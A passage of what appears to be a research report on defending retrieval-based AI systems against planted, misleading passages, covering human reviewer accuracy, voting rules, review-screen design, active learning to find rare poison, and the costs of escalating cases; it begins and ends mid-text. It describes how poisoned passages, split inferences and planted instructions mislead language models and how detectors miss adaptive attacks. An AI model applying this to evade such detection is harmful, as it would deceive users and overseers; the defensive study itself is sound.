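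Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were better than novices at telling fractures from healthy hips. When fractures were rare, experts were more cautious about reporting one, while novices reported them more readily. The evidence for this contrast was fairly weak (*p* = 0.04).

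### Naming the fallacy in an argument

The most direct evidence on faulty reasoning comes from Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, 40 for each of five types: hasty generalisations, personal attacks, appeals to popularity, false causes and circular claims. Language models then rewrote the arguments in more emotional terms, producing 800 further versions. Three crowdworkers with higher education labelled each argument as one of the five types or "none".

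| | Original arguments | Emotional versions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called fallacious | About 91% | About 86% | 5.5% |
| F1 for naming the type | 0.563 | 0.380–0.533 | 14.5% on average |

This F1 is an average over the types. The range for the emotional versions covers combinations of language model and writing technique, and the lowest score came from one model's use of emotionally loaded words.

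The 91% is weak evidence that people can recognise fallacies, because every argument in the study was fallacious. Someone who called them all fallacious without reading them would have scored 100%. The study therefore could not measure false alarms, which were the main weakness of the language models in the fallacy studies described earlier. The F1 is more informative because it measures how well people identified what was wrong, which they often failed to do even on the original arguments.

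Part of the fall may also have occurred because some rewritten arguments contained a different fallacy from the one in the answer key. In a preliminary check of 200 rewritten arguments, 89% kept the original reasoning. Chen, Greschner and colleagues then chose the models and techniques that preserved it best, but some mismatches may have remained in the final versions.

People's performance also varied with how an argument made them feel. Their F1 was 0.28 on arguments that made them feel fear, 0.44 on those that stirred no emotion, and 0.53 on those they enjoyed. These feelings weren't randomly assigned, so the arguments that frightened people may have been harder.

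These results apply best to faulty chains of reasoning, such as the claim that a car ban caused a fall in shop sales, which could be a false-cause fallacy. But the study's arguments were short and complete, whereas a planted document can bury the faulty step in several paragraphs of sound text. The study also does not show whether people would notice a split inference, in which each step can be valid, or a true passage about the wrong year.

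Training might help, although the evidence is thin. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built an AI tutor that questions people about flawed arguments. Twenty participants rated it 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.35 for an ordinary chatbot, but these ratings do not measure whether participants got better at finding fallacies. *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* found that learning from examples improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. This tested judgements of fact, but the same method could be tried with examples of each kind of reasoning attack.

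### Noticing what is missing

A misleading selection of true facts can be harder to catch than a faulty argument, because the fault is in what the text leaves out. The evidence here comes from AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

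*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment in which models caught inserted errors six to seven times as often as omitted items. The proposed explanation is that a reviewer can look only for missing items it can name. This should hold for people too. For example, a reviewer who has never heard of the Best Picture mix-up has no reason to search for a correction.

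Subject knowledge therefore matters most for spotting missing facts and false premises. It matters less for misapplied evidence, which a reviewer can catch by comparing the passage with the question. An operator with few experts could send suspected cases of misapplied evidence to general reviewers, and cases that depend on outside facts to specialists.

### Agreement and majority votes

Agreement between reviewers can be measured without knowing the right answers, so high agreement does not show that the reviewers are right. On a common scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qian's annotators scored 0.74, which is fairly high, but their combined ratings left about 85% of the SilentRetrieval documents unflagged. In Chen, Greschner and colleagues' study, agreement on the type of fallacy ranged from 0.01 to 0.59, depending on the batch of arguments. People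 seem to disagree more about reasoning than about whether a text looks odd.

The instructions given to reviewers can also change the result. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes an AI judge that reviewed the same 100 clinical notes under two definitions of an error. The measured error rate was 35.2% under one and 9.1% under the other. Human reviewers would probably also give inconsistent answers to a vague question such as "Is this passage suspicious?"

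A majority vote improves accuracy only if each reviewer is right more often than wrong. If each of three reviewers independently catches an attack with probability *p*, the majority catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* when *p* is below one half. The table gives the results for two levels of skill.

| Rule for flagging a case | Catch rate if each reviewer catches 40% | Catch rate if each catches 60% | False-alarm rate if each has 10% |
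|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 65% | 2.8% |
| Majority of seven | 29% | 71% | 0.3% |
| Any one of three | 78% | 94% | 27% |

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) observed this reversal in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. Students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven missed more. Voting reduced misses when 25% or 50% of the cells were cancerous.

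Most reviewers are likely to miss the fault in a subtle attack, so a majority vote would overrule the one person who noticed it. Letting any reviewer raise a flag avoids this, but it also lets through everyone's false alarms. A sensible compromise is to treat a single flag as a reason for a closer look. The calculations assume that reviewers' errors are independent. In practice, reviewers with similar training will tend to miss the same attacks, so extra reviewers will help less than the table suggests.

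Epping and colleagues found that asking for probabilities works better than counting votes. In a second experiment, 290 people on a crowdsourcing platform judged cell images, 20% of them cancerous. Some gave yes-or-no answers and others gave the probability that a cell was cancerous. They received feedback on images with known answers, which were mixed in with the rest. When the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images was also 20%, and each image had nine judgements, the yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells.

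The averaged probabilities were mostly too low, so Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to correct them. The correction turns a probability *p* into a new one, *q*:

ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) = α ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + β

α and β are the values that best fit the known answers. If both were 1 (invented values), an average rating of 35% would become 59%, moving the case from "probably clean" to "probably cancerous". When Epping and colleagues corrected each person's ratings and then the group averages, misses fell to about 9%, and false alarms were about 3%. Correcting only the individual ratings made the results worse, with misses of about 55%.

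Applying this to reasoning attacks would require realistic cases with known answers. A correction fitted to crude attacks could be wrong for subtle ones.

### Help from an AI assistant

An assistant can help a reviewer notice something they overlooked. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes researchers choosing papers for literature reviews. In one case, two people both rejected a relevant paper that two language models accepted. The human decision changed after a model's explanation pointed to the information they had missed. Individual cases like this do not show how often such explanations help or mislead.

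People may also give an AI's advice more weight than it deserves. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students estimated how much of a news article a person had written and then received advice. For articles generated by GPT-2, an early language model, they relied more on advice from ChatGPT than on advice from their peers. Relying on good advice helps, but people who rely heavily on an AI can also adopt its mistakes.

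*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors working with language models, argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Qian reports that people flagged 14.7% of the SilentRetrieval documents and the GPT-4 filter detected 14.2%. If both catch the same documents, the filter adds nothing to human review. If their errors are independent, together they catch about 27%. If they never catch the same document, they catch 29%, so even in the best case most of the planted documents get through.

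Litvak's pooled result suggests that several different AI systems may be more useful than one. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, and pooling the systems' warnings would include the mistaken ones.

The kind of help reviewers get probably matters as well. A reviewer can check a quotation or a retrieved document directly, while an AI's explanation is another argument to assess. The explanation may also repeat the attack, because an assistant that has read the planted passages can draw the same false conclusion as the system under review. Shen and colleagues showed that fallacious arguments can change a model's correct answer. Two assistants built on the same model could therefore agree because both were misled.

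It therefore seems safer for an assistant to point to specific words and supply outside evidence without giving a verdict. For the 2024 staffing question, it could highlight "2023" in the passage and "2024" in the question. If the assistant gives a verdict, the reviewer should record their own judgement first, so that the operator can see how often the advice changes correct decisions into wrong ones.

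### What a review screen should show

The following design is an inference from these studies and from the way the attacks work. It has not itself been through an experiment.

| What to show | Fault it should help reveal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The question, with its person, place, date and quantity highlighted | Evidence for another question | The highlighting may omit the condition that matters |
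| The answer with and without each influential passage | Any attack that depends on one passage | An honest passage can change the answer too |
| Passages that change the answer only in combination, side by side | Split inference | Spare copies can hide the dependence |
| Each step of the conclusion, linked to the words that support it | Invalid step | An AI that writes out the steps may fill a gap in the argument |
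| The author and date of each passage | Coordinated planting | A reviewer may reject a true statement because of its source |
| A search box and the question "What fact would change this answer?" | Misleading selection | Searching takes time |

If the screen shows the answer with and without a passage, the reviewer doesn't have to read everything equally closely. The label should be neutral, such as "the answer changes without this passage", because a red warning would encourage reviewers to reject good evidence. When several passages contain the same claim, the screen should also show the answer without any of them.

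For emotional text, the screen could show a plain summary of the argument beside the original. Results from Chen, Greschner and colleagues suggest that this might make the fallacy easier to see. The original has to stay visible because a summary can change the reasoning.

The screen should have a separate question for each fault in the label scheme. Letting reviewers give a probability for each answer would record doubts that a yes-or-no choice hides. "Cannot tell" should also be an option, because forcing reviewers to choose when they don't know would produce wrong labels.

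The operator could add cases with known answers to the queue. In Epping and colleagues' experiment, such cases made up a third of the images, and people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms when half of the feedback images were cancerous. If a third of a review queue were test cases, half of them attacks, reviewers would meet an attack in about 17% of cases even if only 1% of the real cases were poisoned. The operator could also use the test cases to measure each reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate, but they would take up a third of the reviewing effort.

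Time per case is harder to estimate. Chen, Greschner and colleagues paid €360 for 3,000 judgements, or 12 cents each. At an assumed wage of €10 an hour, that pays for about 43 seconds of work. Each judgement covered one short argument and required no research. A case with five passages and a doubtful premise would take much longer, so the screen should direct the reviewer to the few statements on which the answer depends.

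Suppose the system says that a shop is closed on Monday because of two planted passages, one stating that the shop closes on public holidays and the other that Monday is a public holiday. If either passage is removed, the system cannot tell whether the shop is closed. The screen would show the two passages together. The reviewer could see at once that the reasoning is valid and that the answer depends on whether Monday is a public holiday, and could then check a calendar.

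## Active learning: choosing which cases people label

Reviewers have time to label only a small share of what a system retrieves, so how much active learning improves a detector depends on which cases the algorithm selects for labeling. The algorithm selects more cases each time new labels arrive.

### The labelling loop

The process needs a large pool of unlabelled cases, a small set of labelled ones, and a detector that gives each case a probability *p* of being poisoned. It then repeats these steps:

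1. Train the detector on the labelled cases.
2. Score every case in the pool.
3. Choose a batch of cases with a selection rule.
4. Have people label the batch, and add it to the labelled set.
5. Stop if the labelling budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 1.

A budget of 1,000 labels in batches of 100 gives ten rounds. Smaller batches put each label to use sooner but require more retraining. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. More than half of those who answered a question about waiting times would accept a day's wait between batches, so an operator could retrain the detector overnight.

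*From Selection to Generation*, a survey by Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), describes another common rule, which is to stop labeling when performance on a separate validation set no longer improves. This rule is hard to apply when poison is rare. Measuring a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 poisoned cases. If one case in 500 is poisoned, people would have to label about 50,000 random cases to find that many. Test cases with known answers require less labeling, but they cover only the attacks the operator has thought of.

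### Rules for choosing informative cases

Uncertainty sampling selects the cases that the detector finds hardest to classify. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the highest and second-highest probabilities that the detector gives to any label, the usual measures are:

- Least confidence: 1 − *p*₁, where a higher value means more uncertainty.
- Margin: *p*₁ − *p*₂, where a lower value means more uncertainty.
- Entropy: −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*, summed over all labels, where a higher value means more uncertainty.

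When the only labels are poisoned and clean, all three select the cases with *p* closest to 0.5. They can select different cases with the five labels proposed earlier, as in this example with invented probabilities.

| Case | Probabilities of the five labels | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
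| C | 0.56, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 1.30 |

Margin selects case A, least confidence selects B and entropy selects C. Margin is a good choice when the detector keeps confusing two particular labels, such as "false claim" and "invalid step".

Query by committee trains several detectors on the same labels and selects the cases on which they disagree. If five detectors split three to two on a case, its label is likely to be more useful than the label of a case on which all five agree. BALD, a related method, looks for similar disagreement within one neural network by running it several times with random parts switched off.

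Expected error reduction estimates how much each label would improve the detector. Since nobody knows the label yet, the method tries both possibilities for each candidate *x*, retrains the detector each time and weights the results by the current probabilities:

expected error = *p* · error(if *x* is poisoned) + (1 − *p*) · error(if *x* is clean)

Expected error reduction retrains the detector after adding each candidate to the training data with each possible label, then selects the candidate with the lowest expected error. Choosing one case from 10,000 candidates with two possible labels takes 20,000 retrainings, so people would have to limit the method to a sample of candidates. The method estimates error from the detector's own remaining uncertainty, so the estimate is misleading if the detector is overconfident.

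Diversity sampling spreads the labels across different kinds of case. One version, Core-Set, repeatedly selects the case farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled cases from unlabelled ones, then selects the cases this classifier most confidently identifies as unlabelled. Both methods can select a case that the detector scores as almost certainly clean, which uncertainty sampling would select last.

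### Improving the detector or finding poison now

The cases that would teach the detector most are often not the ones most likely to be poisoned. Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026), in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, describe this conflict for people searching large image collections for something rare, such as an uncommon plant. They compare three scores:

- Most ambiguous: 1 − |0.5 − *p*|
- Most positive: *p*
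- Positive-first: 1 − |0.5 − *p*| if *p* is at least 0.5, and *p* otherwise

The table applies these scores to four cases.

| *p* | Most ambiguous | Most positive | Positive-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The most-ambiguous score ranks the case that is almost certainly poisoned last, even behind one with a probability of 0.08. An operator using it would leave a likely attack in place while improving the detector. The most-positive score ranks that case first, but labeling it improves the detector little because the detector already gives it a high probability. The positive-first score ranks the doubtful case at 0.62 first and the near-certain one next, so people label cases below 0.5 only if there is budget left.

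Zaher and colleagues started each search with one example of the target and five other images, and had ten images labelled per round. The positive-first rule found a wider variety of targets and produced better classifiers than the alternatives. However, they tested it on images, and poisoned passages that work in different ways may have less in common than pictures of one plant species.

They measured variety by dividing each target class into clusters and calculating the share in which the search had found at least one example. A similar measure would be useful for poisoned passages, because 30 copies from one campaign teach a detector much less than one passage from each of 30 campaigns.

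The two aims conflict less at the start, when a new detector has hardly any poisoned examples to learn from. Labelling the most suspicious cases then both removes poison and supplies the training data the detector lacks most.

### Twenty poisoned passages among 10,000

Suppose a system has used five passages to answer each of 2,000 questions, 20 of those 10,000 passages are poisoned, and reviewers can label 200. A random selection would contain 0.4 poisoned passages on average. Each poisoned passage has a 98% chance of being left out, so the chance that reviewers see none is about 0.98²⁰, or 67%.

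Now suppose the 500 passages with the highest suspicion scores include 15 of the 20 poisoned ones. If reviewers label 200 of those 500 at random, they should find 200 × 15 ÷ 500 = 6, which is 15 times as many. But they learn nothing about the five poisoned passages among the other 9,500. The table shows the effect of using some of the 200 labels on a random sample of those 9,500.

| Labels for the top 500 | Random labels for the other 9,500 | Expected finds in the top 500 | Expected finds in the rest | Chance of any find in the rest |
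|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 180 | 20 | 5.4 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 150 | 50 | 4.5 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 0.11 | 10% |

Random labeling is a very poor way to find the five. Moving 20 labels to random cases lowers the expected number of finds by 0.6 in the top 500 and raises it by about 0.01 elsewhere.

Random labels are mainly useful for revealing large failures. If the detector had missed 500 passages instead of five, labelling 20 random passages would have a 66% chance of finding at least one of them. An operator who labelled only high-scoring passages could miss a failure of that size indefinitely.

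Labeling random passages also helps estimate the most poison that could remain. By the rule of three, if people find no poison in 20 random passages, the poisoning rate could still be as high as about 15%, or roughly 1,400 of the 9,500 passages. Labeling 20 passages a week for a year would lower that limit to about 0.3%, or 27 passages, if they still found no poison and the rate stayed the same.

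### Running the loop on ZKIP's measurements

Five of the eight measurements that Kumar and colleagues used in their influence classifiers do not require the correct answer, so a working system can calculate them:

- the passage's rank in the search results
- its similarity to the question
- the similarity between the answers with and without it
- the change in entropy when it is removed
- how much it differs from the other retrieved passages

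For the 2,000 questions in the example, calculating these takes 12,000 runs of the language model. The operator could first rank passages by how much removing each one changes the answer. Reviewers would label a first batch, and the operator would then train a detector on the five measurements and choose the next batch. Reviewers can look up the correct answer when they label a case, but the detector must work without it.

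The first batch might contain only six poisoned passages, which makes it hard to choose a detector. Even with all eight measurements, Kumar and colleagues' simple classifier did little better than chance, and only the neural one did well. But a neural classifier can easily memorise six examples without learning anything general, so it would make sense to train it on published examples first and then adapt it with the reviewers' labels.

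The simple classifier relied most on a passage's search rank, followed by its similarity to the question. The classifier performed badly, so this result deserves little weight, but a detector that relied on rank could flag whatever the search engine placed first.

More labels help only if the measurements differ between poisoned and clean passages. Two copies of the same false claim both look harmless in a leave-one-out test, so the detector needs another measurement, such as how much the answer changes when all similar passages are removed together. Detecting misapplied evidence requires checking whether the passage and the question concern the same person, place and date.

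### Starting without labels

At the start, there may be no labelled examples of poison, which is called the cold-start problem. A detector cannot learn to recognise poison without examples, and selection rules that depend on the detector cannot work yet either. If one passage in 500 is poisoned, finding 50 examples by random labelling would take about 25,000 labels.

The usual shortcuts produce a biased sample. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, give the example of searching for news about contraception with the seemingly precise phrase "birth control", which finds articles heavily skewed towards Catholic perspectives. Similarly, user reports would supply mostly obvious errors, and selecting cases with high suspicion scores would supply attacks the filter already recognises. Kumar and colleagues have released 300 poisoned passages based on Natural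 Questions, but these cover only fabricated facts, contradictions and misleading reasoning.

Selection rules that need no labels also have weaknesses, according to *DEUCE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025): random selection gives very variable results, diversity sampling tends to pick easy examples, and uncertainty sampling tends to pick outliers and near-duplicates. DEUCE uses a pretrained language model to guess each text's class before anyone labels it. It then selects texts whose class is uncertain, that are typical of a larger group, and that are spread across topics and guessed classes. This depends on the guesses bearing some relation to the true classes, which is doubtful for attacks that work by misleading language models.

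A language model can also write or label the first examples, but Xia and colleagues warn that having a model label model-written text may reinforce the model's existing biases. An operator can create examples of misapplied evidence more safely by pairing an ordinary true passage with a question about a different year or place. People should check these pairs, since some of the similar records in *Lazy Grounding* may have been false.

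Clean examples are plentiful, and training on many of them helps. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared balanced training sets with sets containing many more clean examples for probes, which are classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. With only one to ten spam emails to learn from, the unbalanced sets raised the best probes' catch rate by about nine percentage points on average. With 50–150 spam emails, the gain was only 1.5 points. On spam text messages, which the probes had not trained on, the unbalanced sets lowered the catch rate by three to six points, so the advantage may not carry over to new attacks.

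Weighting the classes by their size can also help when one class is much smaller than the others. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) tested this on questions sorted into six types, with some wrong labels included. Removing the weighting reduced accuracy, averaged over the types, from 51.0% to 47.8%. The smallest type still made up 4% of the questions, and poison is likely to be far rarer than that.

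### Why a confident mistake can last

Suppose a detector trained only on plain false facts gives a passage of misapplied evidence a 0.02 probability of being an attack. Uncertainty sampling will pass over it in favour of an honest but unusual passage at 0.45. Reviewers mark the unusual passage as clean, and the detector gets better at recognising unusual honest passages. In the next round, the passage of misapplied evidence still scores about 0.02 because nobody has labelled anything like it.

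Silcock and Löwe measured this effect in a search for hate speech attacking a religious group, which made up 1.34% of the training data. They started with 100 labelled comments, 50 of which were hate speech against Muslims, and tested whether active learning would lead a classifier to find hate speech against the seven other groups. They compared eight active learning strategies with random sampling and repeated each test 25 times.

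The test set had 63 comments attacking the other groups. The classifier trained with least-confidence sampling found 2% of them (about one), and the one trained with discriminative active learning found 55% (about 35). The uncertainty-based strategies did worse on these groups than random sampling.

The usual overall scores would have hidden the problem. The F1 of discriminative active learning was not significantly different from the best strategy's, so an operator comparing F1 alone would have had little reason to prefer it. Two variants found fewer of the missing groups. They chose equally from comments the classifier predicted were hate speech and comments it predicted were not, so they depended on the classifier's predictions, which were the source of the error.

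A biased start did much less damage in the other test, which used news articles. The initial examples covered world news but omitted sport, and almost every strategy still found the sports articles, probably because they are easier to tell from the business and technology stories that made up the rest. Reasoning attacks are closer to the hate speech case, since they are written to resemble ordinary evidence.

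Every strategy left a large workload. Precision on hate speech stayed below 0.2, which means more than four false alarms for each correct flag. Poison may also be several times rarer than hate speech was in this test.

### Whether selection beats random labelling

Active learning saves much more labelling in some studies than in others. *Active Learning for Planet Habitability Classification under Extreme Class Imbalance* (2026) reports one of the largest gains. It used margin sampling to train a classifier to find potentially habitable planets, which are very rare in the data. The classifier found 92.5% of them, compared with 45.9% when it learned from the same number of randomly chosen planets. This is a more favourable case than attack detection, because attackers can make their attacks resemble harmless content to avoid being detected.

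In *LLM on a Budget*, Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) at the US Federal Reserve Board reported that their method reduced the number of labels needed by up to 80%. That was the best result across tests on several text datasets with five types of classifier. A large language model supplied the labels, though, and human labels would probably contain different errors.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that the method of choosing cases for people to label made only a minor difference compared with how researchers used the labels afterwards. The study examined how errors in labels produced by language models lead researchers to false conclusions, and whether adding 25–1,000 human labels helps. Its 37 labelling tasks included misinformation and fake news. It compared random sampling, sampling the cases on which the language model was least confident,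 and an active method that learned to predict the model's errors.

Active learning may still help detect poison despite that result, because Baumann and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted to know, for example, whether one party's manifestos contained more right-wing positions than another's. A random sample works well for estimating such a difference, but it would contain almost no examples of something that occurs once in 500 cases.

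Xia and colleagues describe a 2024 fake news study by Rouzegar and Makrehchi, which used the model's confidence to divide the labelling between GPT-3.5 and people. This division reduced costs, although part of the saving came from replacing people with a cheaper labeller.

Language models can also choose the cases. ActiveLLM uses one to pick uncertain and varied texts before any labels exist, and Xia and colleagues report that it improves classifiers trained on few examples. In a poisoned collection, however, the model would have to read the planted text. The tracing tool RAGForensics missed many passages because instructions in them misled its judging model, and a model choosing cases for review could fail the same way.

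Practitioners are fairly positive about active learning. Romberg and colleagues collected details of 33 recent projects with human labellers. Uncertainty sampling was the most common method. Respondents judged active learning effective in 67% of the projects, and 28 of the 33 would use it again. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers invited 601 people who had written papers on active learning.

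The respondents also had trouble predicting the savings, and Romberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which a poor choice of method did worse than random sampling. An operator could reduce this risk by simulating the loop on cases with known labels before paying for new labels. The simulation should leave one type of attack out of the starting set and count how many examples of it each selection rule finds.

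### Wrong and disputed labels

Most active learning methods assume that each case has one correct label and that the labeller always gives it. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) question both assumptions. They separate mistakes from reasonable differences of opinion, because correcting a mistake improves the training data but forcing people to agree can remove information.

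Labelling mistakes do the most harm when poisoned passages are rare. In the earlier example, reviewers labelled 200 high-scoring passages, of which six were poisoned. If they catch 60% of poisoned passages and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones, they will on average label 3.6 poisoned passages correctly and 19.4 clean ones as poisoned. About 84% of the detector's "poisoned" examples would then be clean.

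Having an expert check only the 23 flagged passages would remove most of these errors for about 12% more readings, but it would not recover the 2.4 poisoned passages that reviewers marked as clean. To find some of those, the operator could train a detector on the other cases and send back for review any passage marked as clean that gets a high score. This works only for attacks the detector already recognises.

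Relabelling is less useful when people disagree for good reasons, as they may about whether a page's choice of facts is misleading. One alternative is to train on the share of reviewers who chose each label. If a share *q* of them call a case poisoned, the detector can learn by minimising:

loss = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest when *p* = *q*, so if two of three reviewers call a case poisoned, the detector learns to give it a probability of about 0.67. With a yes-or-no label, it would learn to give the case a probability near 0 or 1, even though the reviewers disagreed.

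Disagreement among people labeling cases can mislead uncertainty sampling, though. A detector that correctly gives disputed cases a probability near 0.5 will keep selecting similar ones, and further labels will only confirm that people disagree. Query by committee can avoid this problem because it gives low priority to cases on which the detectors agree, including those to which they all assign a probability of 0.5.

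Asking reviewers for a short reason helps to tell mistakes from real disputes. Gruber and colleagues describe earlier work in which people explained their labels and then judged whether the explanations were valid. A second reviewer can quickly confirm a reason such as "the passage gives the 2023 figure, but the question is about 2024". If only one of three reviewers noticed the date, averaging their labels would favor the wrong answer.

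### Defences if attackers adapt

An attacker who learns how an operator chooses cases for review may adapt to it. The best protection is to choose a fixed share of every batch independently of the detector, by sampling at random from the whole pool, including passages with the lowest suspicion scores. The active method that Baumann and colleagues tested already includes 10% random sampling, though they added it to make the results more stable.

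The rest of the selection can be partly random too. Luccioli and colleagues describe a rule that makes each case's chance of selection proportional to its uncertainty *u*:

chance of selecting *x* = *u*(*x*) ÷ the sum of *u* over all unlabelled cases

Suppose the 500 most suspicious passages have an average uncertainty of 0.3 and the other 9,500 average 0.01. Their total uncertainties are 150 and 95, so about 39% of the labels would go to passages that the detector scores as almost certainly clean. This makes it harder to predict which passages will be labeled, but it takes many labels away from the passages most likely to be poisoned, so an operator might apply the rule to only part of each batch.

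Using several detectors that rely on different evidence also helps. One could measure how much each passage influences the answer, another look for groups of similar passages, and a third compare claims with outside sources. Reviewers should see cases that only one detector flags, because a majority vote would discard them. The detectors' training data should also differ, since detectors that learn from the same biased examples may miss the same attacks.

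Retraining lets a detector learn from attacks that reviewers have recently found. Kumar and colleagues suggest retraining their retriever periodically for this reason and expect that their classifiers may also need it as attack styles change. But retraining on a schedule achieves little if all the new labels come from cases the old detector already flagged as suspicious. The training set should also include results from the random audits and keep examples of older attacks so that the detector can still catch them. Before replacing a detector, the operator should test both versions on known attacks of every type, and keep the old one running alongside the new one if it catches attacks the new one misses.

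## When to send a case to a person, and what it costs

A detector can estimate the probability that each answer is poisoned, but the operator has to decide how high that probability must be before a person reviews the case. The decision depends on how much harm a bad answer would do, how often reviewers are right, and how much their time costs.

### The escalation rule

Let *p* be the chance that planted text has produced a bad answer. Releasing a bad answer loses *L*, blocking a good one loses *F*, and a review costs *c*. The reviewer has a catch rate *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*. Releasing the answer without review then costs *pL* on average. With a review, the operator pays for the reviewer's time, for the attacks the reviewer misses and for the good answers the reviewer blocks:

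cost with review = *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fF* + *c*

Review is cheaper than release when

*prL* − (1 − *p*)*fF* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > (*c* + *fF*) ÷ (*rL* + *fF*)

Suppose *F* is $5, *c* is $3 and *f* is 0.1. For several values of *L*, the table gives the lowest *p* at which review is worth its cost. All the dollar amounts are assumptions. The catch rates are more realistic. A rate of 60% would fit the scores of the two medical readers in the study by Yang and colleagues, and 15% is close to the share of fluent planted documents that Qian's annotators flagged.

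| Loss from a bad answer | Threshold if reviewers catch 60% | Threshold if they catch 15% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 28% | Review never pays |
| $200 | 2.9% | 11.5% |
| $2,000 | 0.29% | 1.2% |
| $20,000 | 0.03% | 0.12% |

For trivia questions, review is a waste of money unless the filter gives a fairly high probability of an attack. For a question about a drug dose or a large payment, review can be worthwhile even when that probability is well below 1%. A single threshold for all questions would therefore be wrong for most of them. A subtle attack also needs a higher threshold than a crude one, because the reviewer is less likely to catch it.

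The rule requires a probability rather than a suspicion score. An operator can convert scores to probabilities by grouping past cases with similar scores and finding what fraction of each group was poisoned. This takes many cases when the threshold is 0.29%. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to find no poison in about 1,000 cases from a group before the operator could be fairly confident that the group's poisoning rate was below the threshold. If reviewers miss 40% of attacks, they would need about 1,700 cases.

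When more cases are worth reviewing than reviewers can handle, the operator should rank them by expected benefit per minute of review. For example, a simple answer might have a 2% chance of being poisoned and a research report a 4% chance. If *L* is $2,000 and reviewers catch 60% of attacks on simple answers but 30% of those on reports, reviewing either one has an expected benefit of about $23.50. The answer should come first if it takes three minutes to review and the report takes 20.

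### A queue from 100,000 questions

Suppose a system answers 100,000 questions, of which 0.1% are poisoned, and its filter catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases. The filter flags 80 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean cases, so reviewers receive 5,075 cases. At three minutes each, that is about 254 hours of work. Two full-time reviewers could manage this if the 100,000 questions arrive over a month, but if they arrive in one day, the operator would need about 32 reviewers working eight hours each.

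Reviewers who catch 60% of the attacks in the queue and wrongly flag 10% of the clean cases would stop 48 attacks and block about 500 good answers. The other 52 attacks would reach users, 20 because the filter missed them and 32 because the reviewers did.

If *L* is $2,000, the 48 attacks would have cost $96,000. Subtracting $15,225 for reviews and about $2,500 for blocked answers leaves a net benefit of roughly $78,000. Reviewing all 100,000 answers would stop 60 attacks but result in a net loss of about $230,000. So review saves money here only because the filter raised the share of poisoned cases from 0.1% to 1.6%.

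The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Reviews | Hours | Attacks stopped | Good answers blocked | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,075 | 254 | 48 | 500 | $78,000 |
| 1% of questions poisoned | 5,750 | 288 | 480 | 495 | $940,000 |
| 0.01% of questions poisoned | 5,008 | 250 | 5 | 500 | −$8,000 |
| Filter catches 40% | 5,035 | 252 | 24 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Filter's false-alarm rate is 1% | 1,079 | 54 | 48 | 100 | $92,000 |
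| Filter's false-alarm rate is 20% | 20,060 | 1,003 | 48 | 1,998 | $26,000 |
| Reviewers catch 15% | 5,075 | 254 | 12 | 500 | $6,000 |
| Each review takes ten minutes and costs $10 | 5,075 | 846 | 48 | 500 | $43,000 |
| A bad answer costs $200 | 5,075 | 254 | 48 | 500 | −$8,000 |
| Blocking a good answer costs $50 | 5,075 | 254 | 48 | 500 | $56,000 |

An operator is least likely to know the rate of attacks and the cost of a bad answer, the two assumptions that can turn the benefit into a loss. With this filter and these reviewers, review breaks even at about 18 attacks in 100,000 questions. Reviewers would spend about 250 hours whether there were ten attacks or 100, because nearly everything they read is a false alarm.

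### Blocking without review

The escalation rule compares review with release, but an operator can also block every flagged answer automatically. That costs (1 − *p*)*F* per case. For the average case in the queue, where *p* is 1.6%, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|
| Release | $31.50 |
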